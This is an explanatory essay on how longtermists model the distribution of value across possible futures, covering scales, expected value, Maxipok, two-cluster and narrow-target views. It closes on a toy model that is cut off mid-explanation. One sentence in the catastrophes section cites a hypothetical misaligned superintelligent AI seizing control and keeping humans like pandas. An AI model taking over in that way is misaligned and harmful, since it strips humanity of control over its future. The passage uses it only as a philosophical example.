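# How to model the distribution of value across possible long-run futures

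## What it means to give a future a value

A probability distribution over the value of the future assigns probabilities to how good or bad humanity's whole future could be. It ranges from futures worse than extinction, through extinction itself, to the best future that people and their descendants could realistically achieve. These probabilities are degrees of confidence, not frequencies like those an insurer uses, because the future happens only once.

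Most people who want such a distribution are longtermists, who think people today should be particularly concerned that the far future goes well because it could last so long and hold so many lives. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the stronger view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of anything we do now.

Suppose a longtermist can fund either defences against a pandemic that would kill everyone or better institutions in a civilisation that was probably going to survive anyway. If nearly all surviving futures are about equally good, the pandemic defences look like the better use of her money, but if surviving futures differ enormously in value, the institutions might be. To choose, she needs some idea of how probability is spread over futures of different value, as well as the chance of survival. For that, she first needs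 a way to say what a future is worth.

### Adding up value over time

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) defines the value of a future as how much better or worse the universe is for having had Earth-originating intelligent life in it. Anything the universe would contain with or without that life cancels out. The term "Earth-originating intelligent life" is deliberately broader than "humanity" and includes biological descendants who are no longer human, as well as any future digital minds.

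That definition leaves open how to total the value of something that may go on for billions of years. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a curve, v(t), whose height at each moment is the value of humanity at that moment. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve from now until humanity's end, or equivalently the average height multiplied by the duration. For a classical utilitarian, the height is the total happiness at that moment minus the total suffering. Someone else might also count knowledge, art or the state of the environment.

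To do this, Ord has to assume that value is at least roughly quantitative, so that it makes sense to add it up, and that it is separable across time, so that each contribution can be dated and summed over the dates. Many theories of population ethics (the branch of ethics that compares populations of different sizes) meet the second condition, including the view that totals everyone's wellbeing. A theory that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of all the people who will ever live does not, because it makes the value of one century depend on who lives in the others. Ord also does not discount future value, so a happy year a million years from now counts as much as one today.

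The totals can get very large. A typical species lasts about a million years (10,000 centuries), and Ord thinks a civilisation that spread to other stars could last far longer. The value of the whole future relative to the present century is the number of centuries multiplied by how many times better an average future century is than ours. Ord thinks each of these factors could quite possibly be a billion or more. Numbers this large are awkward to handle, and their units mean different things in different moral theories, which is one reason to put futures on a common scale.

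### How gambles fix the scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, build such a scale from two fixed points. They give a value of 0 to extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, and a value of 1 to a best feasible future. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over how well things could go, so the chance of a better one is only about one in ten thousand. It is exceptionally good, but not the best conceivable future.

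Any future X that is better than extinction but worse than the best feasible future can be compared with a lottery that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The value of X is the p at which the lottery is exactly as good as a guarantee of X. For example, X is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between the two outcomes, and less than 0.5 if the gamble is better.

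The same method gives negative values to futures worse than extinction. Suppose a future is so bad that a 50-50 gamble between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction. Its value v must satisfy 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v = 0, so v is −1. If it took a 90% chance of the best feasible future to make up for a 10% chance of the bad one, v would be −9, and the method sets no lower limit on v.

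Here, "as good as" is a moral judgement that depends on the moral theory used, not on how much risk a particular person enjoys. The same future can therefore have very different values under two moral theories.

For the procedure to work at all, a theory's ranking of prospects has to meet four conditions, which come from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
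- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, whatever happens the rest of the time.

Continuity guarantees that the p in the comparison exists, so a theory on which no benefit could justify even the slightest chance of extinction would violate it. A theory on which some futures are incomparable would violate completeness, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their scale can't represent such views. The scale is still compatible with many non-consequentialist views, because someone can rank all outcomes by goodness and still deny that she should always bring about the best one.

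Only differences in value are meaningful, as with temperature, so moving a future from 0.1 to 0.2 is as valuable as moving it from 0.45 to 0.55. A future worth 0.3 might still be wonderful for everyone who lives in it, because the score reflects how much better things could have gone. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this has an uncomfortable implication. Anyone who gives a splendid future less than 0.5 has to say that a 60% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than the splendid future for certain.

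The unit also depends on who is making the estimate, because the best feasible future is a percentile of that person's distribution. If she becomes more hopeful about how well things could go, the future that counts as 1 gets better and the scores of the others go down, even though those futures haven't changed.

If a theory ranks gambles by their average V, a future's score on this scale is Ord's V for that future divided by the V of the best feasible future. The score differs from this ratio if the theory holds that additional good matters less the more good there already is. A future with half the V of the best feasible one might then still score 0.9. In such cases, the theory's ranking of gambles determines the score, because the scale exists to help people compare uncertain prospects.

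### Expected value, and what it leaves out

The expected value of the future is the sum of the values it might have, each multiplied by its probability. If there is a 20% chance of extinction, which is worth 0, and an 80% chance of a future worth 0.5, the expected value is 0.4.

Very different distributions can share an expected value. Here are three invented ones, each with an expected value of 0.5.

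| Distribution | Where improvement could come from |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of 0, 50% chance of 1 | Only from making the zero outcome less likely. Moving one percentage point of probability from 0 to 1 adds 0.01. |
| Certainty of 0.5 | Only from making the surviving future better. A 2% improvement adds 0.01. |
| 25% chance of −1, 75% chance of 1 | From making the bad outcome less likely or less bad. Moving one percentage point from −1 to 1 adds 0.02, and moving it from −1 to 0 adds 0.01. |

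Someone who knew only the average could not tell which of these situations she was in, so she would not know what to work on. In the middle case, spending on extinction prevention would achieve nothing. In the last case, even replacing a terrible future with an empty one would be a gain.

*S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, a short forum post, makes a similar point about V by matching several possible distributions with priorities. If there is a serious chance of terrible futures, preventing or softening them looks valuable however likely extinction is. If terrible futures are very unlikely but good ones vary hugely in value, shifting probability from moderately good futures to astronomically good ones could be better than preventing extinction. Preventing extinction takes priority if extinction and a moderately good future are both likely and the extremes are nearly impossible. The author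 has found no particularly strong arguments for any one shape and suspects that views on the question rest largely on intuition.

The shape of the distribution also matters for estimating the average, because small probabilities of very large outcomes can account for most of it. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate this with the number of future beings. Their example starts with a future that has 10 billion beings per century for a million years. Adding a 50% chance of no future beings only halves the expected number, but adding a 1% chance of a trillion beings per century for 100 million years multiplies it by about 100. Two people who agree about what will *probably* happen may therefore disagree greatly about the expected value.

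### Catastrophes and trajectory changes

An action today can raise the expected value of the long-run future in two broad ways. It can lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. Or it can bring about a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is that does not result from changing the chance of existential catastrophe.

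An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), give the example of a global totalitarian regime that never falls. They also imagine a misaligned superintelligent AI that takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but preserves humans much as people preserve giant pandas. There is a separate dispute over how close to zero a future's value must be for it to count as an existential catastrophe.

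Ord's curves show how the two kinds of improvement compare. One sort of trajectory change, which he calls an enhancement, raises the height of the curve by the same proportion at every future moment, so an enhancement of 1.25% raises V by 1.25%. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangers of the near future, raising that chance to 81% also raises expected value by 1.25%, since 81/80 is 1.0125. Both improvements multiply the expected value of the whole future, so one can choose between them by comparing the multipliers.

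Ord does see a practical asymmetry between enhancing the future and preventing existential catastrophe. An improvement is a real enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise. If later generations would have made the same reform a century on, making it now improves only one century, which is very little on this timescale. Preventing an existential catastrophe passes this test more easily, because the loss is irreversible by definition. The best candidates for real enhancements are changes made before a lock-in, which is a civilisation's entry into a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

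### Splitting an action's impact in two

MacAskill and Assadi turn the distinction into a formula. Write Px for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one takes action x, and Kx for the expected value of the future if one takes x and catastrophe does not occur. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for a baseline action b, in which one simply wastes the time or money. (Forethought elsewhere works with a similar pair under the names Surviving and Flourishing.)

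Count a catastrophe as worth zero. The expected value of the future is then PxKx with the action and PbKb without it. Subtract one from the other, add and subtract PxKb, and the difference becomes:

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb)Kb the action's existential impact. It is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the baseline value of avoiding it. They call Px(Kx − Kb) the action's trajectory impact. It is the change in the value of a future without catastrophe, multiplied by the chance of getting such a future with the action.

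The boundary between the two is partly a convention. Writing the sum as (Px − Pb)Kx + Pb(Kx − Kb) gives the same total but counts the overlap under the other part. More seriously, the formula has no term for making a catastrophe less bad. This omission matters a great deal if some catastrophes are far worse than extinction, but hardly matters if all catastrophes are worth roughly zero. Ord calculates that even if a catastrophe left a tenth of the future's value intact, treating it as zero would only modestly overstate the benefit of reducing risk.

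In MacAskill and Assadi's example, one of the two impacts is positive and the other is negative. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

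Let K be the expected value of a surviving future without the world government, and ignore other catastrophes. The government would raise the chance of survival from 99% to 100% but lower the value of a surviving future to 0.95K, so expected value would fall from 0.99K to 0.95K. The existential impact is +0.01K and the trajectory impact is −0.05K, for a net loss of 0.04K. To break even, the government would have to lower the value of a surviving future by no more than 1%, or remove an extinction risk of at least 5%.

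### Maxipok and the shape it needs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb that leads to the opposite conclusion. Under the rule, which he calls Maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In the example, forming the world government raises that probability from 99% to 100%, so it is the better choice under Maxipok.

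A rule of thumb can have an exception, so MacAskill and Assadi test a more careful version: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would also have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. This is true only if trajectory impact never makes much difference to which actions rank highest.

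One could try to establish that by arguing that trajectory changes from wars, dictatorships and moral revolutions all fade eventually, and that only catastrophes have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would justify a narrower rule than Maxipok. If the effects of everything short of extinction fade, so do those of a global totalitarian regime, and the only thing left to maximise is the chance that civilisation survives in some form. They also doubt the premise, because they think some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

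Maxipok requires almost all the probability to lie either near zero or near one very high value, *whatever anyone does*. A distribution that has two peaks today does not meet this condition if someone could move the upper peak up or down. MacAskill and Assadi also assume that people can meaningfully change the probability of landing in the low group, and that differences in value within each group are tiny compared with the gap between them. They regard both assumptions as innocuous. Under these conditions, Kx hardly differs from Kb for any available action, and trajectory impact almost disappears.

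Someone who holds this two-cluster view would have to describe the world-government example differently, because on that view almost no futures are permanently 5% worse. They could say that authoritarian control creates a 5% chance of a future worth nothing and otherwise does no lasting harm. Px is then 0.95 instead of 1, and the existential impact is (0.95 − 0.99)K, or −0.04K. The loss is the same as before, but all of it now comes from the higher probability of catastrophe, so Maxipok counts against forming the world government.

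## The view that futures are either nearly worthless or nearly ideal

Bostrom made a short case for the two-cluster view in an e-mail about *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead 2013), an essay that criticised Maxipok. The philosopher Nick Beckstead published the e-mail underneath his essay. In it, he accepted that what matters most about people's actions is how they affect humanity's long-term potential, but he saw no robust argument that preventing existential catastrophes was the best way to raise that potential. He thought people might do as much good by improving values, norms or political systems that will last, and that the size of a catastrophe doesn't settle which kind of work achieves more.

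Bostrom replied that permanent lock-in to a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential catastrophe, so his concept covers many of the lasting changes Beckstead had in mind. But he said the concept is more useful to the extent that likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many roughly equally plausible scenarios differ only by degrees, the concept is less useful and people have to resort to "a more complicated calculation". Bostrom saw some reason to expect the sharp split, because extinction is "quite dichotomous" and because many good enough civilisations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they would keep getting closer to the best possible path and their early differences would stop mattering.

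He put this forward only as "a thought". In the same e-mail he conceded that global values and coordination may vary more or less continuously in some scenarios, and that the value of the long-term outcome might vary with them. He also complained that anyone can make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it until only "do what is best" remains. The complaint is fair, since a rule of thumb can be useful even if the picture behind it is rough. Beckstead thought the key question was whether advanced civilisations could settle into a wide range of stable states or would naturally converge on something close to the best. He thought that without high confidence in convergence, the size of the stakes alone was not enough to conclude that existential risk comes first.

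### Dichotomy, and a family of curves

MacAskill and Assadi turned Bostrom's condition into a claim they call Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, the probability distribution over the value of the future is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". Significant probability lies in one cluster at low or near-zero value and in another at high positive value, with little between them. No action can move outcomes outside the two clusters.

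Suppose a forecaster expects a future worth either 0 or 1, but only because she is sure that governments will ignore a treaty that would guarantee a future worth 0.7. Dichotomy is false in this case, because governments could still bring about a future of intermediate value.

The Beta(a, a) family of distributions shows how a distribution can gradually split into two clusters. If futures worse than extinction are left out, value v runs from 0 to 1. The probability density at v is then proportional to v^(a−1) × (1−v)^(a−1), where a is any positive number. The distribution is symmetric, so its mean is always 0.5. At a = 1 the density is flat. As a falls below 1, probability moves from the middle to both ends, and as a approaches 0, the distribution approaches an equal chance of 0 or 1.

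| Distribution | Probability below 0.1 | Between 0.1 and 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 49% | 2% | 49% |

(The percentages are rounded.)

Beta(0.1, 0.1) looks like two clusters on a graph, but it leaves nearly a fifth of the probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone who used that distribution would still have to care about the difference between a future worth 0.3 and one worth 0.6. The third row is much closer to what MacAskill and Assadi have in mind.

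The two clusters can differ in size if the exponents differ. When the density is proportional to v^(0.01−1) × (1−v)^(0.09−1), for example, the mean drops to 0.1, with about 88% of the probability below 0.1, about 8% above 0.9, and only about 4% in between. So people can hold the two-cluster view and still think a near-ideal future is unlikely, as long as they think anything short of one will probably be worth very little.

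### The argument from orders of magnitude

One reason to expect two clusters is that civilisations could differ enormously in size. Suppose a forecaster asks how large the yearly output of an economy descended from today's could become in the next billion years. She thinks growth will either stall fairly early or continue until it reaches physical limits, so she puts most of her probability either below 10^15 trillion of today's dollars or around 10^42 trillion, roughly 10^40 times present world output.

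If value is proportional to output, every future in her lower group is worth less than 10^−27 of the maximum. Some of those futures are trillions of times richer than the present, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they are all indistinguishable from zero. A civilisation whose output is a thousandth of the physical limit still scores only 0.001. Very few futures seem to fall in the middle of the scale.

The idea that growth either stalls or continues until it reaches its limits has some merit. An economy growing at 2% a year multiplies by 10^27 in about 3,100 years. The speed of light would keep a civilisation spreading through space well below that rate, but over a billion years it still seems unlikely to stop at an intermediate size.

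Still, this result depends mostly on the forecaster's assumption that there is a peak at the top. The huge range of sizes squeezes the lower futures together near zero, but it doesn't gather the others near 1. Suppose she drops the two peaks and spreads her probability evenly over the 27 orders of magnitude below the maximum, so that each factor of ten is equally likely (a log-uniform distribution). Her probability then clusters only near zero. Twenty-six of the 27 orders of magnitude lie below a tenth of the maximum, so about 96% of her probability does too. About 3.5% lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and only about 0.2% lies above 0.9.

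A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve over orders of magnitude, gives much the same result. If its median is 10^15 trillion dollars and it is cut off at its 95th percentile, 10^42 trillion dollars, because of the physical limit, then about 99% of the remaining probability lies below a tenth of the maximum.

A single cluster of futures near zero is not enough to support Maxipok. In the log-uniform case, nearly all futures are almost worthless, but the probability density is proportional to 1/v, so value times density is constant and equal ranges of value contribute equally to the expected value. Futures between 0.1 and 0.9 have only 3.5% of the probability but account for 80% of the expected value. Someone with this distribution therefore has good reason to care whether a successful civilisation ends up at 0.2 or 0.8.

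If something keeps pushing a civilisation upwards, it would be strange for it to stop at 1% of the maximum, having already covered 25 of the 27 orders of magnitude. A defender of the second peak might make this argument, but it depends on that push, because closeness in orders of magnitude does not by itself make a near-ideal future likely. Under the log-uniform distribution, a future between 0.01 and 0.99 is about 450 times as likely as one above 0.99.

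A civilisation that has settled 1% of the reachable stars could well go on to settle the rest, so it is easy to imagine a push towards the maximum size. But a civilisation might fill every galaxy it can reach with things that are worth little or nothing, and its future would then be far from the best feasible one. The two-cluster view therefore also needs some reason to think that civilisations will use their resources well.

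### Why good civilisations might converge

MacAskill and Assadi find a reason for this view in Bostrom's remark about the optimal track. On their reading, any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value is good enough to achieve 90%. They compare this to an object passing a planet, which either escapes the planet's gravity or falls in. Likewise, a society above some ethical threshold would drift towards the best future, while one below it would drift towards a future worth almost nothing.

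The simplest mechanism is that people fix problems. If a problem will exist in the future and people can solve it today, Beckstead thinks it is generally reasonable to assume that future people could solve it too. Problems that later generations can fix have no permanent effect on the value of the future. He makes exceptions for flaws that later people won't recognise because their values have changed, and for arrangements so entrenched that changing them takes more effort than it is worth. His example of such an arrangement is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists still use largely because it suited early typewriters. An entrenched keyboard does very little harm, so it isn't a serious problem for a convergence theorist. Wrong values are more serious, because a civilisation that held them wouldn't be trying to correct them.

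Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether future people would come to have the right values. It separates three conditions: most people with power must come to an accurate view of what makes the future good, they must be significantly motivated to act on it, and nothing must already have closed off the best outcomes. For convergence, that motivation must be a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor because she cares about them might carry on even if she learned that something else was better.

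Outcomes that are rare among all the possibilities are often reached when some process pushes towards them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Natural selection also produced flight in animals more than once. If people pursue the best future with as much determination as engineers pursued flight, the rarity of good futures among all possible ones is not a great obstacle.

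Future people may also become much better at working out what is valuable. Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts, some of which better information would resolve. Two people may differ over euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different social consequences. Bostrom has speculated that the human brain is unsuited to philosophy, so that even the most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, the persistence of moral disagreement is weak evidence about what more capable thinkers, including AI systems, would conclude. The historical record also looks encouraging. Almost no one now defends slavery, attitudes to women have changed, and even most dictators now claim to run democracies.

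### How far the evidence of agreement goes

Forethought accepts that these points have some force but doubts that they show as much convergence as the argument needs. People with very different worldviews agree that health and wealth are good, but both are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may end once everybody has plenty of them. A hedonist, who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasant experience, and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases now. But with enough technology, the hedonist might want to create minds in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and the other person might regard those lives as nearly pointless.

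People also agree partly because they face pressure to. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put the church under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Such agreement may not last once the pressure is gone.

People have done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close together now may still end up far apart. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot will be close together after walking ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles. Forethought models reflection as a random walk (Brownian motion in a plane, starting from a shared point). The expected distance of each view from the start grows with the square root of time, and so does the expected distance between any two views, which is larger by a factor of √2. If reflection goes on for 10,000 times as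 long, the expected distance between views is 100 times as large.

This model shows that views would be close at this stage even if nothing pulled the walkers towards any particular place, so their closeness today is poor evidence of a pull. It can't show that views will diverge, because it assumes there is no pull, which is the point in dispute.

The history of moral progress has a similar problem. Anyone brought up with modern values will think history has moved in the right direction, because it has moved towards those values. Liberal values may also have spread for reasons unrelated to moral truth, such as because liberal countries happened to win the major conflicts or because these values suit industrial economies. An economy that no longer needs human labour might favour different values. The trend is not completely clear either. Forethought cites Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev,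 who found that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world on questions such as divorce and homosexuality has grown over the past 40 years, although Forethought says it has not vetted their paper.

Even if moral insight did drive past progress, enslaved people, women and persecuted minorities also helped by protesting, striking and arguing on their own behalf. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do this. Neither could digital minds designed never to complain, or people who are never created. Several of the moral questions that matter most for the long-term future are about beings like these.

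### Rulers who don't want to know

MacAskill and Assadi test convergence by imagining an immortal dictator with power over the whole world. The value of her civilisation could seemingly be anything from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what she wants. A convergence theorist has to say that she would eventually work out what is good and then do it. Forethought reports that a surprising number of readers of early drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* held this view.

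The dictator might not pursue what is morally valuable. She might discover what it is and not care. If people always act on their moral beliefs, she could protect her present aims by making sure she never acquires such beliefs. She might avoid hearing certain arguments, or make binding commitments before she hears them.

One imaginable dictator doesn't refute a claim about probabilities, but most of these failures could also happen without a dictator. Voters in a free society could learn what is best and prefer something else. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, and people might treat a superintelligent adviser the same way. Forethought gives the example of someone choosing a birthday present for his partner. He might strongly suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he could no longer justify giving his partner's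 interests any special weight, but he might still buy the present now rather than give the money to a stranger. Forethought suspects that most people would see their fully reflective selves as undesirably alien, if they thought the idea of such a self made sense at all.

Civilisations could also converge without moral insight, if cultural evolution favoured one form of society so strongly that almost every surviving civilisation ended up with it. Dichotomy would then hold even if that form of society was far from ideal, because it would score close to 1 on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future if fewer than one future in ten thousand turned out better. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that evolutionary forces are so strong. Future people will probably understand those forces well enough to coordinate against them, and an immortal dictator with no rivals would not be subject to them.

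### What very rich people would pay for

A cleverer argument for convergence doesn't need people to be nearly as virtuous. Most people get less and less out of each extra dollar they spend on themselves, whereas each extra dollar spent on moral aims can do as much good as the one before. We can write a person's utility as U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral aims. Her diminishing returns from spending on herself make f strictly concave, while g is linear or close to it.

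Suppose a person's utility is f(x) + g(y), where x is the dollars she spends on herself, y is the dollars she spends on moral aims, f(x) = ln x, and g(y) = y/1,000,000. The next dollar she spends on herself adds about 1/x to her utility, while each dollar she spends on moral aims adds one millionth. She therefore spends her first million dollars on herself and the rest on moral aims. With a fortune of a billion dollars, she gives away 99.9% of it. If she cared about morality a thousand times less, she would start giving only after spending a billion dollars on herself, but with a trillion dollars she would still give away 99.9%.

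The strength of a person's moral concern affects only when she switches from spending on herself to promoting the good, so if future people are rich enough, even those with very weak concern will devote nearly all their resources to it. The only exceptions would be people with essentially no wish to promote the good, and they may be rare. If that is right, getting rich will put a civilisation on the optimal track, even if it doesn't become much more virtuous.

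The argument also works for non-moral preferences that stay linear. Suppose the woman in the example also likes owning things for their own sake, and this adds x/500,000 to her utility. A dollar spent on herself is now always worth more to her than a dollar spent on moral aims, so she never gives anything away, however rich she becomes. With a million dollars or less, she and the original woman would behave identically, so nobody could tell from watching people of ordinary means which of the two they resemble.

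Preferences like hers are easy to imagine. MacAskill and Assadi mention the desire to live as long as possible and to collect cosmic resources as other people collect stamps. Some preferences level off for each person but not for the group. Someone who wants to be richer than as many others as possible is satisfied once she is the richest, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

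Today's billionaires provide a little evidence. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and their giving at around $50 billion a year. That is about 6% of their income, far less than the simple version of the argument implies. But this is weaker evidence against the argument than it first appears, because billionaires probably reinvest most of their capital income, and Forethought estimates that philanthropy may make up 20–50% of their spending. They could also still give the reinvested money to moral aims later. Forethought says only that the evidence "weakly suggests" that greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic.

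Patience might help people gain influence even if generosity doesn't. People who care about future generations have more reason to save than people who mainly want to consume now, so they could eventually own most of the world's wealth. They may also choose to have more children. This is a decent argument that patient values will spread, unless the decisive choices are made first. But patient people can also be selfish or devoted to a mistaken cause.

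The most serious difficulty for the whole argument is that people could support mistaken causes even if everyone were generous. People who spend nearly everything on what they sincerely believe to be good could spend it on endless temples to their favoured god. If they are wrong about what is good, greater wealth and altruism would only lead them to spend more on the wrong things.

### Whether it helps if there is a moral truth

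This raises the question of what the right values would be. In the main argument against widespread convergence in *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought considers two answers and finds problems with both.

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes. If they are right, reflective people at least have something to converge on. But the correct view may not resemble anything people currently care about, and most of them might find it very strange. Some philosophers think that a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates the person who makes it. If so, people who like their present aims have a reason to avoid learning the truth, much as some people avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity. Other philosophers think that a person can fully accept a moral judgement without being moved by it. If so, people could all agree about what is best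 without changing how they act.

If there are no objective moral facts, what morality requires is closer to what a person wants, but there is less reason to expect different people to reach the same moral view. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on someone's own preferences, or on the preferences she would have after ideal reflection. Different people would start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways. They might disagree about how much weight to give simplicity, or how far to let an argument move them from their starting views. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree about which experiences are best, out of a vast range that includes many no human has ever had, and their shared human nature probably wouldn't settle that.

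The argument about subjectivism depends on small moral disagreements causing large losses of value. If two reflective people disagree about which experiences are best, but each would still value the other's ideal future at 0.95, they have converged for practical purposes. Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures is close to ideal, so each person would think the other's ideal future had lost most of the value.

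Forethought concludes that widespread, accurate and motivational convergence looks unlikely even in good conditions, which aren't guaranteed. Humanity could go extinct, drift into a future nobody chose, come to believe false ideas that spread easily, or lock in bad decisions before it has had time to reflect. Forethought is more hopeful about a future in which only some people converge and then trade with the rest.

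MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, had earlier put the expected value of a surviving future at under 1% of its potential. The arguments for convergence and trade first raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%. These are personal estimates with no model behind them, and they are still far lower than they would be if most surviving civilisations came close to their full potential.

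Someone could accept all of this and keep the two-cluster view. She would replace the claim that good civilisations tend to improve until they are nearly ideal with the claim that a civilisation will achieve almost all possible value if it aims at exactly the right thing, and almost none otherwise. Her upper cluster would be small, as in the lopsided curve with a mean of 0.1, and she could read MacAskill's 5–10% as roughly the chance that a surviving civilisation lands in it. Her view would no longer depend on most people converging, but it would require the best uses of resources to be so much better than ordinary ones that a merely wonderful civilisation is worth almost nothing by comparison.

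## The view that most surviving futures fall far short of the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the less demanding claim that few surviving futures would be worth even half as much as a best feasible future unless people deliberately aimed at one. They call this "no easy eutopia". This narrow-target view doesn't require a cluster of futures near 1. The distribution could slope down smoothly from zero, with a fair number of futures worth 0.1, fewer worth 0.3 and hardly any worth 0.8.

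The condition about aiming separates this claim from the question of whether future people will converge on good values. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The narrow-target view says that the island is small, which leaves open how well the crew can navigate. To estimate the size of the target, they consider futures in which civilisation survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. They call a moral theory "fussy" if it implies less than about a 1% chance of a mostly-great future (one worth more than 0.5) under those conditions. The more likely such a future is on a given theory, the more "easygoing" the theory.

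MacAskill and Moorhouse don't find the narrow-target view obvious. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a forum summary of their essay posted under Moorhouse's username, finm, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who are free to live more or less as they like. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and very few animals suffer. Given a choice between this future for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction, they would intuitively take the common-sense utopia. That intuition implies that its value is above 0.1, and probably well above, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best-case future is 1.

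They argue that the intuition is mistaken because a single flaw can remove most of a future's value, and because the best uses of resources may be far better than the ways people would ordinarily use them.

### How one flaw could cost most of the value

Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, cruel punishment and the subjugation of women. Often even the victims did not see that these arrangements were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with most moral outlooks should recognize something comparable today. Opponents of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves suspect that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

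This is decent evidence that severe moral flaws are common and hard to notice. It is weaker evidence about a vastly wealthier civilisation, which could cure preventable diseases at trivial cost and might give up factory farming simply because something cheaper had replaced it. The argument depends on mistakes that wealth doesn't fix, and Moorhouse and MacAskill list many.

On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so the best future might contain enormous numbers of beings with modestly good lives. On a critical-level view, wellbeing adds value only above some positive threshold, and any shortfall subtracts value. A trillion beings with a wellbeing of 1 each are worth a trillion on the total view, but minus a trillion on a critical-level view with a threshold of 2.

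Another example is the treatment of digital beings, who may greatly outnumber biological ones. If people own them as they own software today, these beings could be much worse off than they might have been, even if they don't suffer. But if they get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they could soon control most of society, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values.

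A civilisation could also have the wrong theory of wellbeing. A hedonist might fill the universe with blissful minds, which would miss almost everything of value if autonomy, friendship and knowledge are good in themselves. But if only conscious experience matters, a civilisation of scholars and artists would waste resources that could have supported those blissful minds.

The last example is the settlement of space. The first wave of settlers may capture nearly all the resources anyone will ever be able to reach. If settlers can keep whatever they reach first, a few unusually grasping groups might own most of these resources. Dividing them equally would give a great deal to people who would squander it. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, which others would see as giving up almost all possible value.

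Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would regard as great. They don't claim to know the right answers or measure how much value each mistake would lose, but the losses can clearly be large. Suppose a ruler wrongly discounts future value by 2% a year. Everything that happens more than 400 years from now gets about 0.03% of her total weight, so she would sacrifice all of it to make the next 400 years 0.1% better. If civilisation could otherwise have carried on at the same level for a million years, her choice would destroy 99.96% of its value.

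They also suggest why near-ideal futures seem easier to reach than this. People tend to think that their lives would be almost perfect if they had one more thing, and then want something else once they have it. Similarly, we might think a common-sense utopia would be almost perfect, and notice what it lacked only after getting used to it. I am cautious about this explanation, because people could also underrate a future that was close to ideal once they were used to it.

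### Multiplying the factors

If one flaw can undo an otherwise excellent future, the future's value behaves more like a product than a sum. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

Their toy model gives each future a score between 0 and 1 on each of N factors. Every score is equally likely, and the value v of the future is the product of its scores. The factors are independent, so the mean of v is the product of the mean scores, which is (1/2)^N.

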